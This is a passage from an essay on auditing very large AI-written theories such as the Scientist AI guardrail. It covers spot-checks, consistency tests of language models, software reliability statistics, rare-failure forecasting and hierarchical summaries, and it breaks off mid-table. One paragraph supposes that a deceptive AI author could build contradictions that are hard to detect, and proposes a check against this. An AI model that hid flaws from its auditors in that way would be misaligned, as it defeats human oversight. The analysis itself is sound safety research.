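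The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about what computers can do, but it concerns sparse formulas, in which each fact appears in only a few clauses. For many properties of dense networks, a small sample is enough however large the network is. Scientist AI theories would also be sparse, since each mechanism has few variables. That makes their fragments readable, but it also makes the theories more like the formulas that are hard to check by sampling.

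Bogdanov and colleagues also leave δ unspecified. If it were a thousandth, the theorem would require only 1,000 reads for a theory of a million facts, so it doesn't rule out a test that needs few reads for any particular theory. The theorem covers theories as people would ordinarily write them, whereas some methods re-encode a proof so that a few reads are enough to check it.

Statements can also support each other in a circle, with A resting on B, B on C, and C on A. *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (2026) considers a reader who looks up one item in a network at a time and sees only where its links lead. This reader may have to look up a constant fraction of the network to tell one that is nearly free of circles from one that is far from free of them.

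Circular chains of causes matter for Scientist AI because a causal theory without them can't contradict itself, provided each fact has only one mechanism, which gives its probability from its direct causes. The mechanisms then always combine into one consistent set of probabilities. A computer could check a graph of a million statements for circles in seconds. But the guarantee fails if two parts of the theory contain different mechanisms for the same fact, which could easily happen in a design meant to include many local theories.

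### Small errors that add up and words that shift

A theory can also be consistent and still be misleading as a whole. Kontorovich's calculation for long arguments assumed that steps fail independently. A chain of 200 steps, each 99 percent reliable, is then right about 13 percent of the time. If the steps always fail together, the chain is right 99 percent of the time. If some step is always wrong, but rarely the same one, the chain is never right. A spot-check that estimates the reliability of single steps can't distinguish these three cases.

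Approximations cause similar trouble. A reviewer might reasonably pass an estimate that is 1 percent too high, but multiplying 200 such estimates together gives an answer more than seven times too high. If the estimates are too low as often as too high, most of the errors cancel and the answer is typically off by about 15 percent. Comparing intermediate results with measurements would catch a steady bias before it grew, but only for quantities that people can measure.

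Words can also change their meaning between distant parts of a theory. Suppose the part on drug trials counts a raised enzyme level in the blood as "liver damage", while the part on treatment uses the phrase for a failing liver. "This compound causes liver damage in one patient in five" is true in the first part, and "patients with liver damage should see a transplant surgeon" is true in the second. Together they wrongly imply that a fifth of the people who take the compound should see a transplant surgeon. An expert on trials and an expert on transplants could each approve their own part without noticing the error.

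Someone who suspects that a term changes meaning can search for it and read every use. Reading 2,000 uses at a minute each takes about 33 hours. Doing this for every term would take longer than reading the theory, because a statement with four technical terms would be read four times. Gradual drift is harder to spot, since neighbouring parts may agree closely enough to pass a check while distant parts don't agree at all. Formal notation can tie each term to one definition, but definitions in machine-written proofs can still miss the intended meaning.

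Bengio and colleagues explain the slight inconsistencies they expect by picturing theories as a landscape in which height represents probability. A network that has found a mountain but not its peak will get some details of a theory wrong. They think that more computation will shrink such errors, and that a guardrail should use a stricter threshold for harm when its probabilities are uncertain. The stricter threshold should help when the system can tell that it is uncertain, but it may not help in the "liver damage" case, where two true statements could lead to a confident wrong answer.

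### Which statement is to blame?

When a theory's prediction fails, someone has to decide what to correct. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction depends on other assumptions, including some about the instruments. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, or confirmation holism.

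In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. They kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers looked for another planet, but there was none, and Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained the orbit. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone which assumption to give up.

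The ring of statements has the same problem, since dropping any one of them restores consistency. If a failed prediction depends on 500 statements, any of them could be wrong. Successful predictions are also weaker evidence for any one statement than they seem, because two errors can cancel.

The Scientist AI design partly reflects this, since a theory's weight depends on how well the whole theory fits the data. But a theory can fit well overall even if the fragment a reviewer is reading is wrong. Auditors can narrow down the source of an error if they record which statements each prediction uses. If thirty predictions fail and all of them use a statement that few successful predictions use, that statement is probably the cause. This method works least well when a critical error affects only one rarely tested answer.

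### Are real theories modular?

Real knowledge may be less interconnected than random formulas. Most of pharmacology, for example, doesn't depend on most of geology. If a theory divides into modules with few links between them, one person can master a module and someone else can check the links. A million statements might form 1,000 modules of 1,000 statements each, and a person could read one module in about 17 hours, at a minute per statement.

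Abramsky cites a 1956 theorem of Abraham Robinson that gives this reply some support. Under the theorem, two consistent theories can be combined without contradiction unless one implies a sentence in their shared vocabulary and the other implies its negation. So to check whether two consistent modules contradict each other, it is enough to compare what they imply about the terms they share.

Abramsky points out that this doesn't extend to three modules checked in pairs. One module might imply that a drug raises an enzyme level, another that a raised level always damages the liver, and a third that the drug leaves the liver unharmed. Any two of these are compatible, but the three together are not. Reviewers would have to carry the consequences of each module forward to the next.

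A theory can also have few links per statement without being modular. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Max Cut, Max E2Lin(q), and Unique Label Cover* (2022) shows that the hard networks Bogdanov and colleagues construct are expanders, in which each point has only a few links but no large part is nearly separate from the rest. Random clauses are similar. A lemma in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) covers almost all large random formulas with more than three clauses per fact. If the facts in such a formula are split into any two groups, each with at least a third of the facts, then at least a third of the clauses mention facts from both groups.

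Several kinds of evidence could show that a given theory is modular:

- A computer could search for a way to divide the theory into large parts that few statements cross. If only 1 percent of statements cross the division, the parts are nearly separate, at least as far as the stated links go. If the search fails, a good division might still exist.
- Auditors could alter modules at random and see whether answers elsewhere change in ways the stated links don't explain. This could reveal hidden links, such as a shared word. If 300 random alterations have no such effect, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of alterations would.
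- The system could answer questions with known answers, some within one module and some drawing on several. If it does much worse on the second kind, the modules probably don't fit together well.

Contradictions should be easier to find in a modular theory. *A Model of Random Industrial SAT* (2019) studies random formulas whose facts form communities, to model formulas that arise in industry. When every clause stays within one community, the whole formula can become contradictory because a single community has too many clauses for its size. A reader could find that fault without looking at any other community. But modularity helps less with questions that cut across modules, and a guardrail may face many of these. To judge an agent's plan, it might need to combine chemistry, shipping rules and the habits of a particular company.

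### Hard cases and typical cases

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues shows that some theories can't be checked by a reader who sees too little of them. It doesn't show that a theory learned from data will be one of them. The results about random formulas hold for nearly all formulas of their kind, but they depend on picking facts without regard to meaning. An AI's theory describes one world, and true statements about one world can't contradict one another, so any contradiction must involve a false statement. If the false statements are few and come from the same misread trial, most of the conflicts may lie within small fragments. Nobody knows how often that would happen, because nobody has built such a theory.

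Limits on reading also matter less for computers, which can read a million formal statements in seconds. They still have to find the contradiction, and the theorem of Chvátal and Szemerédi rules out short resolution proofs for large random formulas. Engineers still use programs based on resolution to settle industrial formulas with a million clauses or more, because those formulas have structure that the programs can exploit. A theory in plain language would first have to be translated into formal notation, and a translation error could create a contradiction or hide one.

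The hard cases matter more if the theory's author might want to deceive its readers. A learned theory is unlikely to become a hard case by accident, but Bogdanov and colleagues give an explicit method for constructing the contradiction in the trade example, and a capable system could use a similar method. Developers could guard against this by requiring a single causal graph, with one mechanism for each fact, and having an independent program check the whole graph for circles.

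## What does asking the theory for its consequences show?

In a query, a person describes a case, the inference machine works out what the theory implies about it, and the person compares the answer with an experiment, a known result or another answer from the same system. Because the answer depends on many statements at once, a query can expose a fault in how they combine, which reading fragments one at a time can't do.

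### One query, step by step

Suppose the theory of one million statements covers medicine. A reviewer asks how likely liver damage is in a 74-year-old who takes 200 milligrams of a certain drug every day for a year, and the inference machine returns 12 percent. The reviewer then looks for a clinical trial with similar patients. The system must not have seen the trial in training, because the theory got its weight by fitting the training data.

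One patient's result can't show that 12 percent is wrong. If the true rate is 20 percent, the reviewer needs results from about 150 patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Checking small probabilities takes far more cases. If the system puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million and the true risk is one in 10,000, people would have to watch about 30,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

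Answers take a lot of work to check, but each one depends on many statements. If every answer draws on 500 statements, spread evenly over the theory, then 3,000 queries have a 78 percent chance of using any given statement at least once. Someone who reads 3,000 statements has a 0.3 percent chance of reaching it. Real queries wouldn't spread so evenly, and an answer can use a wrong statement without revealing the error. If the error changes the answer from 13 percent to 12, a reviewer would need a trial with more than 8,000 patients to notice.

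Bengio and colleagues point out that some questions have no proper answer, because a probability "given X" is undefined when X has probability zero. Suppose the theory rules out two safety valves failing together, and an engineer asks what would happen if they did. Any number would satisfy the training objective, so the engineer would get a precise but arbitrary answer. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude such questions. That prevents arbitrary answers, but it also stops people from exploring events that the theory has wrongly ruled out.

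### Is the theory wrong, or the inference?

A single comparison tests the theory and the inference machine together, so when an answer disagrees with the trial, the theory may be wrong about the drug, or the machine may have derived the wrong answer from a correct theory.

The inference machine can be wrong because it only approximates. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, saying how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains is easy, but working back from wet grass to rain means weighing every other cause, such as snow or a sprinkler, and everything else the question leaves out. In the worst case, 30 unstated yes-or-no facts give about a billion combinations to add up, and 300 give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The neural network learns to estimate the total without adding up every combination.

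Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish three probabilities: the true probability, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data, and the network's estimate of the ideal reasoner's answer. Better data or better starting assumptions close the gap between the first two, and more computing power closes the gap between the last two. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that departs from the ideal in a coordinated, harmful way. But their argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether even an ideal reasoner could recognise the relevant hazards from the data. Queries with known answers are one of the few ways to find such mistakes.

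Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that a model can get the numbers right and still combine them wrongly. He gave language models a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged fast and some slowly, and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it fast regardless of which line it came from. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 answered 0.375. The right answer is lower, 0.275, because most of the fast-charged batteries came from the newer line, where fast charging did less damage. Yet when Potash asked separately for the numbers needed to work this out, the share of each line and the success rate within each, GLM got them all right.

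If a theory can generate its own examples, auditors could test the inference machine separately from the theory. The Scientist AI design already has the world model produce simulated cases for training, and auditors could hold some back for testing. Suppose the theory generates 100,000 imaginary patients, and the inference machine, given only their ages and doses, assigns some of them a 12 percent chance of liver damage. About 12 percent of that group should have liver damage in the simulation. If they do, but the rate among real patients is different, the error is more likely to be in the theory. The method works best for common cases, since events that are rare under the theory will hardly ever appear in the simulation.

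Auditors could also give the system more time and see whether its answer changes. Scientist AI could answer directly, or take longer and average over intermediate statements that a second component proposes. An answer that keeps changing with more time suggests an inference error, while a stable wrong answer suggests an error in the theory. This is a rough guide at best. When Potash reworded the same questions, the wordings that drew longer reasoning from current models did not make their answers more consistent.

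An error of inference can also cause an error in the theory that people see. In the 2025 design, the inference machine may help to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and if it underestimates the fit of a good theory, that theory loses weight. The system could also fail to generate the right theory. Bengio and colleagues accept that no feasible search is sure to find every good theory, and they suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't miss something people already know.

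### How many right answers are enough?

Engineers of safety-critical software met a similar problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program is reliable enough for an aircraft. The best-known requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the requirement through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years.

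People would have to decide what counts as a failure for a theory, such as approving a plan that later injures someone. Showing that fewer than one query in a million fails takes about three million queries without a failure. Even at a rate of exactly one in a million, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over the next million queries.

Littlewood and Strigini also reached a blunter result. After any run of tests without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of getting through an equally long run is only about one half. The derivation is short if every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The chance that n queries all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For 2n queries the average is 1/(2n + 1). So the chance that n more succeed, given that the first n did, is

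(n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

The same reasoning gives the chance of any longer or shorter run:

| Clean queries so far | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that the next million are all clean | Time to mark the answers at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 hours |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 50% | 16,700 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 75% | 50,000 hours |
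| 19 million | 1 in 6.3 million | 95% | 317,000 hours |

Marking three million answers would therefore take three times as long as reading the whole theory. A computer could ask the questions and, where the correct answers are already recorded, mark the theory's answers too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that doubts then shift to the testing equipment and to whatever decides which answers are right. If a second AI marks the answers and makes the same mistake as the theory, it could mark the wrong answers as correct every time.

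Correcting errors as they turn up helps, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A critical error in a theory would be similarly hard to find if it affected only an answer that people seldom need. As with spot-checks, a clean record from before a correction counts for less afterwards.

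A clean record also applies only to the kind of use that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real ones, and that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Three million correct answers to doctors' questions would be little evidence about how a theory would handle the plans a hostile agent might submit to a guardrail.

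Other evidence can raise confidence above the one-half limit. If people have good reason to be 99 percent sure that a program contains no faults, its chance of surviving any number of uses is at least 99 percent. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini said this kind of evidence deserved more attention. It suits a short program with a mathematical proof, and perhaps a small part of a theory that several experts have read in full, but nobody could be 99 percent sure that a million statements about the world contain no mistake.

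The system could avoid errors by declining hard questions. Yoshua Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would estimate how far to trust each answer and could reject questions it can't answer reliably. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he described sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that with enough data and computing power people can trust the confident answers, although "unknown" may conceal something the system could have worked out. This is sensible for a guardrail, which can block whatever it is unsure about. Auditors would still have to report refusals alongside failures, because a system that refuses nine questions in ten may make no errors and still be of little use. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of data and computing power, so a real system could be confidently wrong.

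### Answers that ought to agree

For most of the topics people care about, no one has a list of correct answers. In the same interview, Bengio gave the examples of psychology, history, society and what people want. Reviewers can still check whether a system's answers agree with each other. If it gives a 60 percent chance that a drug is safe and a 60 percent chance that it isn't, reviewers know without a clinical trial that at least one answer is wrong.

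In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to systems whose answers people can't easily check. They found that a chess program stronger than any human could rate equivalent positions differently, and that GPT-4 could predict that a sports record would get worse in a later year, which is impossible. Paleka and other colleagues later turned such consistency tests into a betting game for language models that forecast events. A forecaster that gives each of two opposite outcomes a 60 percent chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, where the winning ticket pays a dollar. Someone could sell it both tickets for $1.20, pay out one dollar and keep 20 cents whatever happens. This guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency, and forecasters with smaller inconsistencies also tended to be more accurate.

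Potash tested a harder kind of agreement, the law of total probability, which matters for Scientist AI because its two routes to an answer should give the same number. In one of his examples, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The chance that the plant closes should equal

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

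The correct values give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of the five probabilities in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then compared the direct answer with the total calculated from the other four.

He put 1,590 such questions to each of seven current language models. The two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct and combined answers. The least consistent, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a gap of 0.37 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about nine points for a probability near 50 percent. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from variation across wordings, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's gaps varied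 about as much across wordings but centered on values other than zero, so part of its inconsistency would remain after averaging.

Potash also knew the right answers, so he could test whether consistent answers were more accurate. In every model, larger gaps came with larger errors, and the average error for large gaps was roughly two to five times that for small gaps. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. The check is still useful, because reviewers can send the inconsistent answers to an expert first.

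They can't simply adopt one of the two answers, though. When the two differed widely, Gemini's combined answer was usually closer to the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was usually closer.

Agreement between the direct and combined answers is much weaker evidence than disagreement. When the two agreed to within 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. At 50 percent, that is about five to ten percentage points. Most of the error came from questions that described the evidence in words such as "usually", while Potash scored the answers against numbers that the models weren't given. Some of the mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague word, but reviewers of a real theory will also have to judge vague claims.

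A theory can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose the medical theory has swapped the safe doses of two drugs throughout. The probabilities that follow from it will all agree with one another, but doctors who rely on it could kill their patients. A causal theory with no circles and only one mechanism for each fact is always consistent, whatever it claims about the world, and so is an average over several such theories. If the answers computed from a theory of this form disagree, the inference machine must be at fault, so coherence checks test the inference and hardly test the theory.

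Coherence checks may even become less informative about inference if developers train for them. The Scientist AI training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a trained system should do better on such checks than the models Potash tested. But training could make two conflicting answers consistent either by correcting the wrong one or by making the right one wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that the objective also rewards fit with the data, and that only the ideal reasoner's answers minimise it. That is a good reply for a fully trained system, but auditors of a partly trained one should keep some kinds of coherence check out of the training.

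### Judging climate models by their outputs

Global climate models are too large for anyone to survey, and climate scientists already judge them by their outputs. Each model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Some models run to more than a million lines of code, written by many people over decades. Scientists use the models to simulate the past century and compare the results with measurements.

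In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that these comparisons can't show which part of a model is responsible for its successes or failures. Programmers adjust the treatment of clouds, oceans and ice to one another, and often make up for a fault in one part by changing another. Lenhard and Winsberg saw this as a form of confirmation holism, the problem Duhem raised for experiments in physics. They concluded that understanding such a model part by part is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and therefore expected different models to keep giving different forecasts.

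A theory can match past data well and still predict poorly under new conditions. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl compared models that reproduced twentieth-century warming about equally well, although some responded at least twice as strongly to carbon dioxide as others. The more responsive models had assumed less total heating, largely because they included more cooling from particles in the air. These two choices offset each other over the past century but may not in the next, when the mix of gases and particles will be different. A medical theory could likewise match every past trial because two of its errors cancel, then fail for a new kind of drug.

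Modellers try to deal with this by separating verification, which checks that the computer solves the equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the world. The same division separates inference error from theory error. Winsberg has argued that people can't keep the two apart in practice, because they adjust the equations and the method of solving them together until the output looks right. Another philosopher, Margaret Morrison, replied that he exaggerates how entangled they are. Her reply is easier to accept where engineers can test a small component against an exact solution. The held-back simulations would give auditors of an AI theory a similar test, at least for common cases.

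Climate models also have support beyond matching the past. They include well-tested physics, such as the conservation of energy, and they have made successful forecasts. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA predicted a temporary global cooling of about half a degree Celsius, which is roughly what happened. Nobody could have tuned the model to match cooling that hadn't happened yet. An AI-written theory could gain the same kind of support if the AI had to record the theory's forecasts in advance.

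Comparing independent models, as climate researchers do, would be harder with AI-written theories. Agreement between climate models from different institutes is informative, even though the institutes borrow ideas and code from one another. Several theories from one AI system would share the same training data and network, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

### The question nobody asks

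People tend to ask a theory about dangers they already suspect. The 2026 guardrail design has the same limit, since it estimates probabilities only for harms that someone has listed. If a medical theory counts only injuries within thirty days as "harm", reviewers could ask thousands of questions about harm, compare every answer with thirty-day trial results, and find no errors. They would discover the omission only if someone thought to ask about later injuries.

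Asking something broader, such as whether a plan will seriously injure anyone in any way, avoids the need for the list. But a broad question makes the inference harder, and often nobody knows the right answer. Reviewers could also have a second AI write the questions, or generate them at random from the theory's vocabulary. Random questions would reach neglected parts of the theory, though a great many of them wouldn't matter.

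The words in a question may not mean what people think, either. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of his programme might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that statements about unobserved things would drift away from their ordinary meaning. He suggested tests that compare their meaning with the way an ordinary language model uses the same words. Such tests could catch a large change but might miss a small shift in a technical term, especially one that few people use.

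Reviewers may also ask the right kind of question and still miss the rare case in which the answer fails. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a way to estimate how often such failures occur, even if none appears in testing. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The method uses the statistics of extremes, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast rare behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

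A guardrail based on Scientist AI would return the same number each time someone repeats a query, so auditors would have to measure something else, such as how close it comes to approving harmful plans. Suppose it blocks any plan with an estimated risk of harm above 1 percent, and auditors give it plans that they know are harmful. The lowest estimate is 40 percent among the first 100 plans, 20 percent among 1,000 and 10 percent among 10,000. The lowest estimate halves with each tenfold increase in plans, so if the trend continues, the guardrail will approve its first harmful plan after about 20 million, even though it blocked all 10,000 that the auditors tried.

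Another method, called importance sampling, is to search for failures and then correct for having searched. If a suspicious kind of query makes up 0.01 percent of ordinary use but half of the test, each failure among those queries counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, compared this method with extending a trend in a small language model's internal signals. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, its estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the search never finds.

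Extending a trend also assumes that results worsen gradually before a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned against that assumption for software, where specific, non-obvious combinations of events cause failures and similar inputs can have very different results. A theory with a critical error may behave the same way. If one wrong statement classes a nerve agent as a harmless solvent, the guardrail could estimate a near-zero risk for a plan to release it, even if the other 10,000 plans had wide margins.

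## Can a summary of summaries stand in for reading the theory?

Spot-checkers pick statements at random, and people who ask queries tend to ask about dangers they already suspect. A hierarchical summary gives reviewers an overview to start from. An AI summarizes groups of the theory's statements, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the whole theory. A reviewer reads the top summary first, then the summaries beneath any part that looks doubtful, down to the original statements if necessary.

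If each summary covers ten items, a theory of one million statements needs 100,000 summaries at the lowest level, then 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If each summary or statement takes a minute to read, a reviewer can get from the top to any statement in about an hour by reading ten items at each of six levels. A spot-check of 3,000 statements takes fifty hours. In the same time, the reviewer could read every summary in the top four levels and follow about 60 branches from there to the bottom.

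### A world model built to be read from the top

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, makes the best case for reading a huge theory through layers of summaries in his 2025 *Research Agenda*. He wants a process that turns a large body of data into a "world-model" in symbolic language, organised so that people who learn the upper levels can quickly find specific information below. He compares reading it to understanding a large codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That is hard, but programmers do join large projects without reading every line.

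Ruthenis observes that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand the body by learning about cells, tissues and organs. They can also reason from the whole to a part. To predict what a recession will do to one company, an economist can model the whole economy and then work out the effect on that company, ignoring all the others. Ruthenis infers that people can understand the world in "locally simple" steps, each simple enough to hold in mind once the earlier ones are familiar. He takes this to be a fact about the world as well as about human minds.

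The idea has a mathematical form in research on "natural abstractions", the high-level concepts that very different minds should all find useful. Let x1 to xn describe the parts of a system, such as small regions of a gas, and let H be its high-level state, such as temperature and pressure. Then

P(x1, …, xn | H) = P(x1 | H) × … × P(xn | H)

Someone who knows H learns nothing more about one part by examining another. Ruthenis argues that the shortest complete description of the data would use this structure, because information that many parts share needs to appear only once, at the level above them. A process that compresses the data hard enough should therefore find the hierarchy. If the process measures description length in a language people can read, it should also avoid black boxes, since it would have to spell out every parameter of a neural network.

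To understand one piece of such a model, a reader would have to trace its terms back to definitions in the starting language, then work forwards again. This can take much longer than following one branch down a summary. If every definition uses three others and the chain goes back six steps, the reader may need up to 1,092 definitions, which would take about 18 hours at one minute each. Terms shared between definitions would reduce that.

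Unlike a summary, Ruthenis's hierarchy loses nothing, because its upper levels are part of the theory and its lower levels add whatever the upper ones leave out. But the equation also implies that readers can't check the details from the upper levels. A fact about a single part, such as a wrong dose for one drug, appears only at the bottom, so someone could know the upper levels perfectly and still have no hint of the mistake.

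One of several objections from readers of the agenda cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex model can still be easy to navigate. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people use it by retrieving the information they want. His reply works for people who want to use a theory, but less well for people who want to check one, because finding the right Wikipedia article doesn't show whether the others contain mistakes.

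Another critic pointed out that some programs are very hard to understand even in a readable language, and that the shortest are sometimes the hardest, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on compression. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and hopes practical adjustments will help. Critics also doubted his claim that people can already read their own mental models, since experts can't explain much of what they know, such as a scientist's sense of which project is promising. He concedes that people can't break down all their concepts into basic parts, but thinks a model as understandable as our own concepts would be good enough.

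A third objection was that a system could work out endless facts about the world, so it needs goals to decide which are worth knowing. Ruthenis answered that developers could limit the data, and that the model could store building blocks and combine them only on request. People can easily imagine a triangular light bulb, for example, but they don't until someone mentions it. Storing only building blocks makes inspection harder, because if a theory contains everything needed to work out a recipe for a nerve agent but doesn't state the recipe, even a perfect summary of its statements will not mention one.

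It is also unclear whether anyone can build such a model. One commenter thought that it would take a revolution in program induction (automatically constructing programs from data), and that Ruthenis had not explained why he would succeed where that field had not. Ruthenis believes that newer mathematical tools make the problem easier, and he optimistically estimated that building the model would take three to five years.

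### How exceptions disappear on the way up

An ordinary summary has to leave things out. Suppose the theory contains a vital exception, such as a common painkiller being deadly to people with a rare enzyme deficiency, and each of six rounds of condensing keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. If it doesn't, a reader who sees nothing odd at the top has no reason to open the branch that contains it. For the exception to reach the top 99 percent of the time, each round could lose it no more than about once in 600 times.

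Reviewers can improve their chances by reading a lower level in full:

| Level read in full | Reading time | Chance that the exception is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 summary | 1 minute | 53% |
| 10 summaries | 10 minutes | 59% |
| 100 summaries | 1.7 hours | 66% |
| 1,000 summaries | 17 hours | 73% |
| 10,000 summaries | 170 hours | 81% |
| 100,000 summaries | 1,670 hours | 90% |

These odds are much better than random sampling offers. In 17 hours, a spot-checker can read 1,000 statements, which gives a 0.1 percent chance of coming across the exception.

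But the 90 percent can't apply to every exception. If a one-minute summary has room for three points, the top summary can mention three exceptions and the 100 summaries two levels down can mention 300 between them. If the theory has 1,000 vital exceptions, most will be missing from both levels. The summariser could combine them into a line such as "some of these drugs are dangerous for some patients", but that would be true of nearly every branch, so it would not help a reader choose one.

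The losses may not be spread evenly over the six levels either. An AI that doesn't recognise an exception as important will probably drop it in the first round. If all the losses happen in that round, someone who reads all 100,000 of the lowest-level summaries still has only a 53 percent chance of seeing the exception.

Contradictions are harder to preserve than exceptions because both conflicting statements must survive until their branches meet. If the branches meet only at the top, each statement must survive five rounds of summarizing, and the chance that both do is about 35 percent.

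Summaries can also mislead without omitting anything that looks important. Under the thirty-day definition of "harm", a summariser might truthfully write "these 400 drugs cause no harm in healthy adults", and every higher-level summary could repeat the claim.

### What AI-written summaries leave out

Researchers have used this procedure on books for years. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained models related to GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in stages. The models learned to summarise short passages and then to combine summaries, so people could judge each step without having read the book. About 5 percent of the book summaries were as good as human ones. Current models are far better, and many can process a whole novel at once. But at 200 words a statement, the theory in the running example would be as long as about 2,000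 novels, so an AI would probably still have to summarise it in stages.

A summary can be accurate and still incomplete. In 2024 Yekyung Kim and colleagues collected AI-written summaries of 26 recent books and asked people who had read each book to check the claims, 3,158 in all. About 90 percent of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were faithful to the book, but the readers also found that all the models left out important material. People can check a summary's claims by looking them up in the book, but they have to know the book to notice what the summary leaves out.

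Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that were broader than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. Leaving out a few words can turn a finding about some patients into a finding about patients in general, which would matter a great deal in a medical theory.

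Litu Ou and Mirella Lapata (2025) noted that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify false claims, so they tried giving the summariser passages from the source document again as it merged. This improved the results for the Llama 3.1 models they tested. An AI summarising a large theory could similarly look up the original statements when it writes the upper levels of the summary.

A second AI could compare each summary with the ten items below it and report what is missing. In 2025 Harvey Fu and colleagues tested a simpler version of this task by giving models a text and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 70 out of 100 on texts of a few thousand words. Newer models may do much better, and an ordinary program can find deleted passages when the rest of the wording is unchanged. But summaries reword everything, and nearly all their omissions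 are intentional, so the checker would have to judge which ones matter. None of these studies measured how often one vital exception survives six rounds of summarizing, so the 90 percent in the example remains an assumption.

### Summaries that never hide a violation

Some summaries of computer programs come with a stronger guarantee. In 1977 Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a theory of how to analyse a program without running through all its possible states. The analysis replaces exact values with a coarser description that covers them all, such as "between 0 and 100", and follows that description through the program. If the description includes no forbidden state, the program can never reach one. If it does include one, the program may still be safe, so the analysis can raise false alarms.

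In symbols, let S be the set of cases that a group of statements describes, α(S) the summary, and γ(α(S)) the set of all cases that fit the summary. The summary is sound if

S ⊆ γ(α(S))

so that every case the statements describe also fits the summary. If each level covers the one below it, the top covers every statement, however many levels there are.

Suppose a group of statements gives the standard courses of three drugs, and a reviewer wants to know whether any course exceeds 4,000 milligrams in total:

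| Drug | Daily dose | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 mg | 2 | 1,000 mg |
| B | 50 mg | 30 | 1,500 mg |
| C | 500 mg | 20 | 10,000 mg |

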